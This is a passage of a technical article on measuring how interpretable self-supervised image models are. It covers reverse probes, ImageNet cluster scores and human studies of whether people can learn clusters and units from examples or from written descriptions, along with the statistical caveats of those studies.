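| Blue circle | (1, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) |

A linear probe for shape is right every time, because all the squares are on the left and all the circles are on the right. No straight line separates the colours, because the red clusters are at two opposite corners and the blue clusters are at the other two. A line that cuts off one corner would be right on 75% of the pictures, but training with the usual logistic loss gives weights of zero, so the probe is right only 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A researcher who looked only at the probes would conclude that the model had learned shape and ignored colour.

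The reverse probe takes the labels "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" as input. Suppose that, for each cluster, it gives a weight of 5 to the two labels that apply and 0 to the others. A red square then scores 10 for its own cluster, 5 for each of the two clusters that share one of its labels, and 0 for the cluster of blue circles. When the probe converts these scores into probabilities, the right cluster gets 98.7%, and larger weights bring this arbitrarily close to 100%. The labels therefore supply all the information about the cluster, which is $\ln 4$ nats, or 2 bits. The shape labels alone would supply only 1 bit. The other bit comes from colour, which the linear probe missed.

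A linear reverse probe adds up label weights, so it cannot express every combination of labels. For example, it could not separate a cluster of red squares and blue circles from a cluster of blue squares and red circles. This limitation seems acceptable, since few people would regard "red squares and blue circles" as a single concept.

### Scores for MoCo, DINO and supervised models

For the full test, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi used k-means to divide the vectors of ImageNet's training images into 1,000 clusters, five times for each model. ImageNet provides only one label per photograph, so they used other trained networks to add more. The added labels covered 600 object categories from the Open Images dataset, 91 objects and 91 kinds of background from the COCO dataset, 365 types of scene, 102 scene attributes, 23 materials, 47 textures, 11 colours and a few properties such as photographic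 style. Including ImageNet's own, there were about 2,300 labels.

They argue that errors in the automatic labels are small compared with the other noise in the comparison. But these errors may not be random. If a material classifier mistakes glossy plastic for metal, and the model under test also groups glossy plastic with metal, the reverse probe will score the model as having a "metal" cluster.

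These are some of their results, as percentages. NMI is normalised mutual information, and reverse accuracy is how often the reverse probe predicts the correct cluster out of 1,000. MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3 are later versions of MoCo, and ViT-Base is a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches.

| Network | Model | Linear probe accuracy | NMI | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MoCo | 60.6 | 55.9 | 34.4 |
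| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 59.6 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 75.3 | 68.7 | 55.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | – | 83.2 | 76.2 |
| ViT-Base | MoCo-v3 | 76.7 | 79.1 | 70.5 |
| ViT-Base | DINO | 78.2 | 81.5 | 73.0 |
| ViT-Base | Supervised | – | 94.4 | 92.0 |

Models that do better on the linear probe mostly do better on the reverse probe too. With ResNet-50, however, DINO is slightly ahead of MoCo-v3 on the linear probe but about four points behind on reverse accuracy. Reverse accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points across the five clusterings of each model in the table, so the choice of clustering doesn't explain the gap. A second training run of either model might still have changed it. Using a vision transformer instead of ResNet-50 added about 2 points to MoCo-v3's linear probe accuracy and 11 to its reverse accuracy.

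Methods that use clustering during training, such as SeLa, tended to do better than others with similar linear accuracy. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi argue that this is not because the test uses k-means, since MoCo-v3, which does not cluster during training, was among the top models, and the clustering methods use a different procedure from the test. SeLa's own clusters did worse than k-means clusters of its vectors, with a reverse accuracy of 29.2% against 33.1% for 3,000 clusters. They attribute the difference to SeLa's requirement that its clusters be about the same size.

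### What each group of labels adds

Leaving out part of the vocabulary shows which labels the score depends on. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi trained a reverse probe for several ResNet-50 models, first with ImageNet's labels alone and then adding one group of automatic labels at a time. The first column of numbers below is the NMI with ImageNet's labels alone, and the other columns are the changes in points.

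| Model | ImageNet only | Objects | Scenes | Materials | Textures | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 47.70 | +2.73 | +2.92 | +2.93 | +1.04 | +0.21 |
| MoCo-v2 | 57.39 | +2.43 | +2.09 | +2.03 | +0.43 | −0.24 |
| SeLa-v2 | 63.29 | +2.23 | +1.69 | +1.69 | +0.03 | −0.45 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.69 | +1.51 | +0.32 | +0.21 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

Extra labels can't reduce the true mutual information, so the negative numbers must come from imperfect training of the probe. Changes of a few tenths of a point are too small to interpret. The larger changes show that the original MoCo grouped images by setting and material as well as by object, while MoCo-v3's clusters followed ImageNet's categories more closely and other labels added little. MoCo-v3 was trained without ImageNet's labels, so this match is surprising at first. One possible reason is that researchers develop these methods partly by checking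 ImageNet accuracy and keep the versions that score well.

The "other" group, which covers the presence of text, sentiment and photographic style, adds almost nothing. This is surprising because the 2020 study found clusters of low-quality photographs. A problem with the style labels may explain the discrepancy. CLIP compared each photograph with phrases such as "a noisy, grainy image", and a phrase became a label only if its similarity score was at least 0.5. CLIP's raw similarity scores are usually well below 0.5 even for good matches, so if the threshold was applied to them, nearly every photograph would have had no style label.

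The probe can also help researchers interpret individual clusters. They find two clusters that it often confuses when it has only ImageNet's labels, add a group of labels, and check whether it confuses the clusters less often. The labels whose weights differ most between the two clusters then suggest what separates them. For example, two MoCo-v2 clusters both fit the label "French horn", and the probe could distinguish them only after it received labels for people. In one of them, someone is playing the instrument. Other pairs differed in whether a bird was flying or perched, or whether a photograph showed the inside or outside of a building.

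These weights can suggest descriptions, but they are not descriptions themselves. The probe has about 2,300 weights for every cluster and can reach a high score by adding up many weak clues. A cluster can therefore be predictable from labels even if no short phrase would let a person recognise it.

### The advantage of supervised models

The supervised models score highest by far, but the test favours them. They learned to separate ImageNet's 1,000 categories using the same photographs that appear in the test. The test then divides their vectors into 1,000 clusters and gives the reverse probe the same 1,000 labels as part of its input. If a supervised model had learned its training labels perfectly, each cluster could correspond to one label, and the probe would only have to match them.

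Two results in the paper's appendix suggest how much the ImageNet labels matter. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi used only the automatic labels to predict each photograph's true ImageNet category, with 46.8% accuracy. They also used the automatic labels to predict the clusters of self-supervised models, with 40.3% accuracy for MoCo-v2, 46.9% for OBoW (which learns by predicting which local visual patterns an image contains) and 47.6% for SeLa-v2. By this measure, ImageNet's own categories, which an ideal supervised model would reproduce, are no easier to express in other labels than the best self-supervised clusters.

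The paper does not make this comparison or score a supervised model without the ImageNet labels. The automatic vocabulary also lacks ImageNet's fine distinctions between breeds and species, which puts ImageNet's categories at a disadvantage. The comparison therefore gives reason to doubt that the supervised models' lead, 17 points of reverse accuracy on ResNet-50, measures how much easier they are to understand, but it does not show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. A fairer test would exclude labels that any of the models were trained on and use photographs that none of them were trained on.

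A related test applied the reverse probes, without retraining, to new photographs from ObjectNet, a dataset that shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 20.6% for SeLa-v2 and from 46.9% to 12.2% for OBoW. Some of the fall may come from the automatic labels, which are probably less accurate on such pictures. It could also mean that labels that fit a cluster on ImageNet may not fit it elsewhere.

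### Newer models and forced names

The published reverse-probe scores only cover models up to 2021. The project's repository, *Quantized Reverse Probing*, lists its code, models and data as "coming soon", which may have made it harder for others to add scores. For newer models, the closest comparison with labels again measures overlap with marked regions. In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) studied eight self-supervised models, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, along with CLIP and a supervised vision transformer. They divided each model's patch vectors into 27 clusters and paired these one to one with 27 labels from the COCO-Stuff dataset, choosing the pairing with the highest total agreement.

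This procedure gives every cluster a name, even if the name is a poor fit. In the large version of DINOv3, some clusters consisted of patches near the top or bottom edge of the image, regardless of what the image showed there. The procedure named them "ceiling" and "floor", understandably, since ceilings tend to be at the top of photographs. These names would mislead anyone who used them to predict how the model treats a new image.

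Yu and colleagues measured how much clusters depend on position by computing the mutual information between a patch's cluster and its position. They compared this with the mutual information between the true labels and position, because sky and ground also have typical positions. Across models and layers, clusterings that depended more on position overlapped less with the labels, with a correlation of −0.59. Some negative correlation is built into this comparison, because any dependence on position beyond that of the labels counts as error.

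Overlap can also be low because the existing labels have no category for a concept. The large version of iBOT, another self-supervised model, grouped heads with heads and legs with legs across people and animals more consistently than the smaller version did. A person could easily name those groups, but if the labels separate people from animals and have no category for heads, a cluster of heads will overlap poorly with all of them.

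## Testing whether people can learn a concept from examples

Dataset labels can't show whether people would recognise a cluster of heads. Researchers can find out by testing people directly, as Laina and colleagues did with clusters from SeLa and MoCo.

### One trial, step by step

In each trial, a program draws ten reference images at random from a cluster. It then draws two query images, one from the rest of the cluster and one from outside it, and shows them in random order. The participant, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk (a website for small paid tasks), picks the query image that fits the reference images better.

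Let $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c$ be the ten reference images, $x_0$ the query image from the cluster and $x_1$ the other one. A coin toss $z$, which is 0 or 1, sets the order, so that the participant $h$ sees $x_z$ first and $x_{1-z}$ second. Picking the right image amounts to working out $z$, and the learnability of the cluster is

$$C(\mathcal{X}_c) = P\big(h(\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c,\ x_z,\ x_{1-z}) = z\big)$$

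The probability is taken over new draws of the images, new coin tosses and new participants. Guessing gives 0.5, so a score of 0.75 is only halfway between guessing and always being right.

The formula leaves open where the wrong image comes from. Laina and colleagues use two rules. A random negative can be any image outside the cluster, and with 3,000 clusters it usually shows something quite different. A hard negative comes from the most similar other cluster, $c^*$:

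$$c^* = \arg\min_{c' \neq c} \lVert \alpha(\mathcal{X}_c) - \alpha(\mathcal{X}_{c'}) \rVert, \qquad \alpha(\mathcal{X}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is a vector that represents image $x$, and $\alpha$ is the average vector of a cluster. The program takes the wrong image from the cluster whose average is closest to that of the tested cluster. If the tested cluster contains snow leopard portraits, the wrong image might well be a full-body view of a snow leopard.

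Laina and colleagues mention other variants that they did not try. A researcher could show several wrong images at once, or restrict the whole collection to one subject, such as dogs, so that every wrong image would be fairly hard to rule out.

### Scores for SeLa and MoCo

The study tested ten clusters from each of the seven purity bands. Each cluster had 20 trials, and three people answered each trial, giving 60 answers per cluster and 600 per band.

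For comparison, Laina and colleagues ran the same test on 20 ImageNet categories, using random negatives, and participants were right 99.0% of the time. The categories included zebras, king penguins, geysers and manhole covers, which are so distinctive that the result is mainly evidence that participants understood the task and paid attention. A random guess is wrong half the time, so at most about 2% of the answers could have been random guesses. People would presumably score lower on ImageNet's many dog breeds.

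These are the results for the self-supervised models, in percent correct:

| Purity | SeLa, random negatives | SeLa, hard negatives | MoCo, random negatives | MoCo, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 64.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
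| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 63.8 | 99.5 | 64.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

With random negatives, SeLa's clusters scored 71.8% in the lowest purity band and at least 94.2% in every other band. Learnability therefore rises steeply with purity at first and then levels off. Even when purity was about 0.5, people recognised new members of a cluster almost as reliably as they recognised zebras. Discarding every cluster with a purity below 0.8 would therefore have removed many that people understand.

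The lowest band is harder to interpret. Laina and colleagues noticed that clusters of very low purity often consist of blurry or grainy photographs, and that in others it is hard to tell what the images share, if anything. A score of 71.8% could mean that most of these clusters are slightly learnable, or that some are easy to learn and others impossible.

### Hard negatives and over-split clusters

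With hard negatives, scores fell to between 55% and 75% for both models, even for clusters that people had recognised almost perfectly against random negatives. People could score this low even if they had understood the clusters. If a model has split images of zebras into three clusters with no visible difference between them, a participant who has to choose between two zebras can only guess.

Laina and colleagues think this happened often, because with 3,000 clusters the hard negatives frequently showed a very similar concept or the same one. They conclude that learnability with hard negatives is not a good indicator of coherence by itself. It is informative alongside the score for random negatives. When the score is low with hard negatives and high with random ones, people can see what a cluster is about but not where its boundary lies. Most of the table fits this pattern.

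They did not test one prediction that follows from their explanation. If the low scores come from splitting the images too finely, then dividing MoCo's vectors into 1,000 clusters instead of 3,000 should raise the scores. If the scores stayed low, the model would be separating images by something that people can't see even when the groups of images are large.

The study also has no hard-negative score for ImageNet categories. After seeing ten photographs of one terrier breed, people might distinguish it from the most similar breed with little better than 65% accuracy. Without a hard-negative score for ImageNet, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop is specific to groupings that a model made without labels, and how much would occur with any fine distinction, including those people make.

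### The interval for one band

SeLa's score in the lowest band corresponds to 431 correct answers out of 600, or 71.8%. Laina and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 68.0% to 75.4%, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which works directly with the binomial distribution. If $X$ is the number of correct answers in 600 independent trials with success probability $p$, the ends of the interval solve

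$$P(X \ge 431 \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 431 \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

A result of 431 or higher would be very unlikely if the true rate were below 68.0%, as would a result of 431 or lower if the true rate were above 75.4%.

The normal approximation gives nearly the same interval here. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.718 \times 0.282 / 600} = 0.018$, and ±1.96 standard errors gives 68.2% to 75.4%. But the approximation fails near 100%. For MoCo's clusters in the 0.7–0.8 band, all 600 answers were correct, so the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower limit of $0.025^{1/600}$, or 99.4%.

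Each cluster has only 60 answers, so a score of 72% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The study can therefore compare bands much better than individual clusters.

### Agreement between participants

Because three people answered each trial, Laina and colleagues could also check how often they agreed. They report Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

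where $D_o$ is how often two answers to the same trial differ and $D_e$ is how often they would differ by chance. The right image comes first in about half the trials, so $D_e$ is about 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, because three people who all pick the same wrong image agree perfectly.

Agreement between participants can show whether some trials were easier than others, which accuracy alone can't. For MoCo's clusters in the 0.8–0.9 band, people were 64.3% accurate with hard negatives. They might have seen a faint difference in every trial, or a clear difference in a little over a quarter of the trials and none in the rest. If all the trials were equally difficult, two people would agree on 0.643² + 0.357² = 54% of them, and alpha would be about 0.08, but the reported value is 0.22. In the purest band, where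 accuracy was 74.8%, equal difficulty would give an alpha of 0.25, but the reported value is 0.52. Some trials must therefore have been much easier than others, as one would expect if the model split some subjects by a visible difference and others without one.

These values are only a rough guide because Laina and colleagues don't explain how they coded the answers, and one of their highest values is hard to reproduce. A single wrong answer among 600 should lower alpha to about 0.993, but they report 0.998 for SeLa's 0.8–0.9 band.

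The differences in difficulty also affect the confidence interval, which assumes 600 independent answers. Three people who answer the same trial see the same 12 images, so if the wrong image resembles the reference images, all three are likely to answer incorrectly. The 60 answers about one cluster are also related, because they all depend on whether that cluster has a subject people can recognise.

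The published interval is wide enough for a claim about these particular clusters and trials, but it is probably too narrow for a claim about all of SeLa's clusters in the band, because the study sampled only ten of them. If four clusters had scored 100% and six had scored 53%, the mean would still be 71.8%, but a 95% interval calculated from the ten cluster scores would run from about 54% to 89%.

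For this reason, the 18-point gap between SeLa and MoCo in the lowest band is weaker evidence than their separate intervals suggest. By chance, the draw of ten clusters may have included a few more for SeLa that people could not learn.

### Similar tests for single units

A research group in Tübingen developed a similar test for single units and applied it to Inception V1, an older image classifier also known as GoogLeNet (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*). Unlike the classifier's outputs, its internal units have no names, so explaining them resembles explaining a self-supervised model.

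In the main version, a participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Both photographs come from the extremes of the unit's range, to give people the best possible chance of choosing correctly. The ten participants were right 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs, 82% when they were synthetic images that a program had optimised to activate the unit, and close to 50% when there were no reference images.

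A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number and type of reference images. Accuracy was 73% when participants saw one strongly activating photograph and 91% when they saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating ones. People who knew such networks well did no better than people who didn't. Three participants said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image.

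In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. They scored between 66% and 68% with reference images, depending on the type of image, and still scored 60% without any.

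Participants could do this because many units respond to the main object in a photograph, so the copy in which that object is still visible is a sensible guess. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing that copy would score 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area. On this task, the reference images added only about 7 percentage points to the score people got without them, so comparing 67% with the usual 50% would overestimate their value. Agreement between participants was at most 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

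The largest of these studies, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), applied the 2020 test to 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine models, with 30 participants per unit. Participants had to pass practice trials and answer five obvious questions, called catch trials, hidden among 40 real ones. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling units rather than single answers, which accounts for much of the dependence described above. With photographs as reference images, all nine models scored about 80%, and newer and larger models did no better than GoogLeNet. Two of the nine were versions of CLIP and the rest were classifiers, so none had learned from images alone.

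The scores depended heavily on using extreme query images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the 2023 test on two models, using somewhat less extreme query images that started at the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. Units that were easy to understand in the original test were not necessarily easy to understand in this one.

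They considered whether the harder version was unfair, since the reference images were still those with the highest activations and might show something different from the new query images. They argued that it was fair because the activation values form a smooth distribution without separate peaks. This is not a full answer, because the subject of the images can change gradually as activation falls, without leaving a gap in the values. The drop therefore shows that people could not predict the unit's behaviour from its top images, but the cause could be the unit, the choice of images or both.

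### Above chance with uninformative examples

Colin and colleagues suspected that participants in these tests could find the right image without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating reference images all show corn, and one of the query images does too, a participant can pick the other by elimination.

To test this, they reran the experiment on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. The replacements contain little or no information about what activates the unit. If the test measured only understanding, participants should have scored 50%.

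| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Correct with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% interval | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Correct in the original 2023 test | 83% | 80% |
| Points above the uninformative score | 23.0 | 26.4 |

In the original test, ResNet-50 appeared easier to understand than ViT-B/32. Once each score is measured from its own baseline, the order reverses.

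The reversal is less certain than the flaw in the original scores, because it depends on correcting for the baseline by subtraction. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains are practically tied. Participants gained 23.0 of a possible 40.0 points (57.5%) with ResNet-50 and 26.4 of a possible 46.4 (56.9%) with ViT-B/32. The intervals also treat every trial as independent, although each participant answered 40 of them. The control is still strong evidence that a three-point difference in the original scores doesn't reliably show which model people understand better.

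Borowski and colleagues had run a control without any reference images, and accuracy was close to chance. This showed that the two query images did not give away the answer by themselves, but because the control removed all the reference images at once, it could not show what participants learned from the weakly activating ones. Together, the two controls suggest that most of the extra accuracy came from the weakly activating images, although the experiments used different networks.

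### How far the fault reaches the test for clusters

The cluster test of Laina and colleagues doesn't include the negative examples that caused this problem. Participants see only ten members of the cluster, so they can't rule out a query image by comparing it with examples from outside the cluster. The query images are also ordinary members of their clusters rather than the extremes of a scale.

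SeLa's clusters are all the same size. If one picks a cluster at random, then a member and a non-member, each of any two images from different clusters is therefore equally likely to be the member. Someone who sees only the two query images cannot do better than 50% on average over all 3,000 clusters, whatever rule she follows. This is only approximately true for MoCo, because its clusters vary in size.

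However, the average can hide differences between bands. Many clusters in the lowest band consist of poor photographs, while a random negative is usually a normal photograph. People shown no examples might tend to pick the clearer image. Their baseline in that band would then be below 50%, and the score of 71.8% would understate what the examples taught them. If they tended to pick the stranger image instead, the baseline would be above 50% and the score would overstate what they learned. The study had no trials without reference images, so it is unknown which way people lean.

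A different shortcut probably matters more. When the wrong image is chosen at random, a participant can succeed with a much broader idea than the one that defines the cluster. More than a tenth of ImageNet's labels are breeds of dog. Suppose a cluster contains dogs asleep indoors, and a participant notices only that the reference images show dogs. About nine times in ten, the wrong image does not show a dog and she answers correctly, and the rest of the time she guesses. Her expected score is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, although she cannot tell this cluster from the model's other clusters of dogs. Unlike the participants in the 2026 control, she has learned something true from the examples, but her score does not show that she has learned the whole concept.

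Control trials would separate these possibilities. Trials with only the two query images would give a baseline for each purity band. Trials with ten reference images drawn at random from the whole collection would test whether people favour unusual or ordinary-looking images when the examples contain no information about the cluster.

The most useful control would replace the reference images with images from the nearest neighbouring cluster and keep the same query images, one from the original cluster and one chosen at random. For instance, a participant would see dogs running on grass and then choose between a dog asleep on a sofa and a teapot. If people scored about as well as they did with the original references, their success would depend only on the subject that the two clusters share. If they scored much worse, they must have learned something more specific from the original references.

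## Testing whether a description can replace the examples

To measure describability, Laina and colleagues kept the pairs of query images from the first test and replaced the ten reference images with a short description of the cluster. Each cluster had one description, written by hand. For the 20 ImageNet categories, the description was the category's name.

Every pair includes an image from the cluster, so a worker who answered all 20 trials for one cluster could learn it from those 20 images rather than from the description. Laina and colleagues therefore allowed each participant only one answer per cluster per day. The whole study, including the tests with examples, had about 12,000 trials with three answers each, and they report 25,829 participants. If these were all different people, each gave about 1.4 answers on average, so they had little chance to learn a cluster by repetition.

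With $D_c$ for the description, the describability score is

$$C(\mathcal{X}_c, D_c) = P\big(h(D_c,\ x_z,\ x_{1-z}) = z\big)$$

This is the learnability formula with words in place of the examples. Laina and colleagues point out that it mixes two factors, the coherence of the cluster and the quality of the description. A simple model of the participant shows how. Suppose she regards the phrase as either fitting an image or not, picks the image it fits, and guesses if it fits both or neither. If the phrase fits a share $a$ of the cluster and a share $b$ of the images outside it, she is right with probability

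$$a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b)$$

A small $a$ lowers the score, but the score alone isn't enough to tell why $a$ is small. The images may have so little in common that no short phrase covers most of them, or the writer may have missed what they share.

### Scores with examples and with descriptions

These are the percentages of correct answers with random negatives, for the same clusters and the same query images:

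| Purity | SeLa, examples | SeLa, description | MoCo, examples | MoCo, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

For ImageNet's own categories, people scored 99.0% with examples and 95.6% with the names, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. The names did worse even though people had gathered these pictures by name. Two of the 20 names may be responsible, because a correct name can be a poor description for a reader who doesn't know it. ImageNet's "admiral" and "monarch" are butterflies, and someone who reads only "admiral" may look for a naval officer, find none and guess. Each category accounts for 5% of the trials,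 so one name that left everyone guessing would lower the average by 2.5 points. This is a conjecture, because the study gives only the average for the 20 categories and participants may have seen fuller names than those in its list.

Above a purity of 0.4, replacing the examples with a description lowers the score by only about one percentage point on average, for both models. Most of these purity bands score higher than the ImageNet names. This doesn't show that the clusters are easier to describe than ImageNet's categories, because the cluster descriptions were written for this purpose, while the category names already existed.

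In the lowest band, SeLa's score rises from 71.8% to 84.2% when descriptions replace the examples. Both tests used the same ten clusters, so an unlucky draw of clusters can't explain the gap. Laina and colleagues attribute such gains to descriptions like "low quality photo", which can be more explicit than a few examples. Participants given that phrase only need to compare the sharpness of the two query images, instead of looking for a shared subject. If 80% of the cluster's images and 10% of the other images looked poor, these participants would score 85%. The score with examples would then be lower partly because people overlooked a shared property, and the cluster would be more coherent than its learnability suggests.

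In MoCo's lowest band, accuracy instead falls from 89.8% with examples to 78.3% with descriptions. People could learn most of these clusters from examples, but the descriptions left something out. Under the simple model, a phrase that fits 57% of a cluster and nothing outside it scores 78.3%. Laina and colleagues note that a description of a less coherent cluster may capture only a subset of it. If a cluster is half boats and half seabirds, ten random examples will almost always include both, so a participant who sees them will accept either. A participant who reads "boats" has to guess whenever the correct image shows a seabird, and scores 75%, but the description "boats or seabirds" would remove the need to guess.

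Automatically generated captions scored 83.7% on the same ten MoCo clusters, which shows that better wording was possible. At least part of the gap therefore comes from the human descriptions rather than from a limit on what words can convey.

### Descriptions that are true but too broad

A description that is too narrow for a cluster loses many points, but one that is too broad may lose almost none. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates both faults with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that is active only on the pets. The correct description is "pet", while "dog" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad.

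In a forced choice between images from this collection, "dog" would score 83% by the formula above. "Animal" would score only 50%, because every wrong image also shows an animal. Adding 594 photographs without animals would leave the score for "dog" at 83% but raise the score for "animal" to 99.7%, because the wrong image would almost never show an animal. "Animal" would be no more accurate as a description than before, but the test would no longer reveal that it is too broad.

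SeLa's clusters are smaller still, each containing one in 3,000 images. A phrase that fits a whole cluster and one other cluster of the same size would lose less than 0.02 percentage points against random negatives. Laina and colleagues report that their automatic system gave 21 SeLa clusters the same caption, "dogs playing in the grass". If that caption fitted every image in all 21 clusters, it would score 99.7% on each one, although only one in 21 of those images belongs to any given cluster.

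Oikarinen and colleagues checked for this bias in 18 measures of how well a description matches a unit. They took the correct set of images for a description, doubled it by adding random ones, and counted how often each measure fell by more than 0.001. One measure was AUC, the probability that a description fits a random member better than a random non-member, with ties counted as half. The forced choice estimates the same probability when its negatives are random. AUC fell for only 59% of units on average, and it was least sensitive for rare concepts. Intersection over union, the overlap measure used in Network Dissection, fell for nearly all units. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes the same leniency for language models, in tests that compare a description with active and random examples.

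Hard negatives make the test sensitive to breadth, because $b$ becomes the share of the neighbouring cluster that the phrase fits. If the phrase fits both clusters completely, the score drops to 50%. However, Laina and colleagues used hard negatives only in the tests with examples. Their high describability scores are therefore good evidence that the descriptions convey a cluster's general subject, but weak evidence that they convey what separates it from similar clusters.

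Another way to catch a description that is too broad is to collect new images that fit it and count how many the model assigns to the cluster. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a text version of this test for language models. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". The description matched existing text that activated the feature, but new text written from the description did not activate it much. This test has the opposite bias, since a description that is slightly too narrow will pass.

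### Telling a poor description from an indescribable concept

The describability of a concept, as opposed to that of one phrase, is the best score that any description of reasonable length could reach:

$$C^*(\mathcal{X}_c) = \max_{D} C(\mathcal{X}_c, D)$$

Nobody can try every description, so the score of the best one found is a lower bound on how well words can replace the examples. A high score shows that a description can replace them, at least against the negatives used, but a low score may only mean that the writer missed a better description. The length limit is necessary because without it, a writer could describe an incoherent cluster by listing everything in it.

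A researcher should ask several people to describe each concept separately, and should let them decline. In the user study for *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people named sets of images in one or two words or wrote "no pattern". Two words are probably too few for many clusters, but the option to decline is useful because it spares the researcher from testing forced guesses. Even confident descriptions need testing, since Colin and colleagues found features that people named confidently but inaccurately.

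The writers do not have to agree on one description. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many units have a single correct description, because some respond to several things and others to graphic patterns that have no name. They recommend measuring how well a description matches the unit instead of how closely it resembles a reference description, and testing it on images that were not used to write it. Showing the writers some images from the nearest cluster as well would help them know which differences matter.

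In this invented example, a model has a cluster of parked bicycles, and the nearest other cluster contains bicycles with riders. Three people each describe the first cluster. The scores for their descriptions follow from $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b)$, and the scores for ten example images are assumed.

| Shown to participants | Fits the cluster | Fits random images | Fits the nearest cluster | Score, random negatives | Score, hard negatives |
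|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bicycle" | 98% | 1% | 96% | 98.5% | 51% |
| "Parked bicycle" | 90% | 0% | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| "Red bicycle against a wall" | 30% | 0% | 0% | 65% | 65% |
| Ten examples | – | – | – | 98% | 91% |

With random negatives alone, the researcher would choose "bicycle", which does barely better than guessing when the negatives come from the nearest cluster. With hard negatives, she can see that "parked bicycle" is the better description and does almost as well as the examples. If she had asked only the third writer, she would have seen 65% for the description against 98% for the examples, and might have concluded that words can't convey this cluster.

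The comparison with examples also matters when every description fails. Suppose no phrase scored above 55% with hard negatives. If the examples scored 52%, the descriptions probably failed because people can't see where the cluster ends. If the examples scored 91%, people would be seeing something that the descriptions leave out. In that case, the more writers had tried, the stronger the evidence that the concept can't be put into words, though another writer could still succeed.

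The highest of several scores is likely to be partly due to luck, so the researcher can choose the best description using half of the answers and report its score on the other half.

### The reviewers' objections

Reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, raised some of these problems with the paper by Laina and colleagues. One suspected that random negatives made the tests much easier and might explain the high scores. Laina and colleagues added the hard-negative results for examples, and the reviewer accepted this and raised the paper's rating. The objection still applies to the descriptions, for which they added no such results.

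Another reviewer objected that descriptions such as "a close up of a snow leopard" contain the class name and so give away the answer. The reply was that a cluster is not a category with a known label, so its description doesn't reveal a solution. This seems right, because the task is to identify the model's grouping, and SeLa has more than one cluster of snow leopards. But when the alternative is a random image, participants can choose correctly from the words "snow leopard" alone. They don't need "close up", which distinguishes this cluster from the one with full-body views.

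The same reviewer doubted that lay participants could judge fine-grained groups of unfamiliar objects. The same problem affects descriptions, as "admiral" may already have shown. A birdwatcher and a randomly chosen worker could score very differently when the description is a species name, so describability depends partly on who reads the description. Laina and colleagues did not persuade this reviewer, but the other three recommended acceptance, and the area chair considered the concerns properly addressed.

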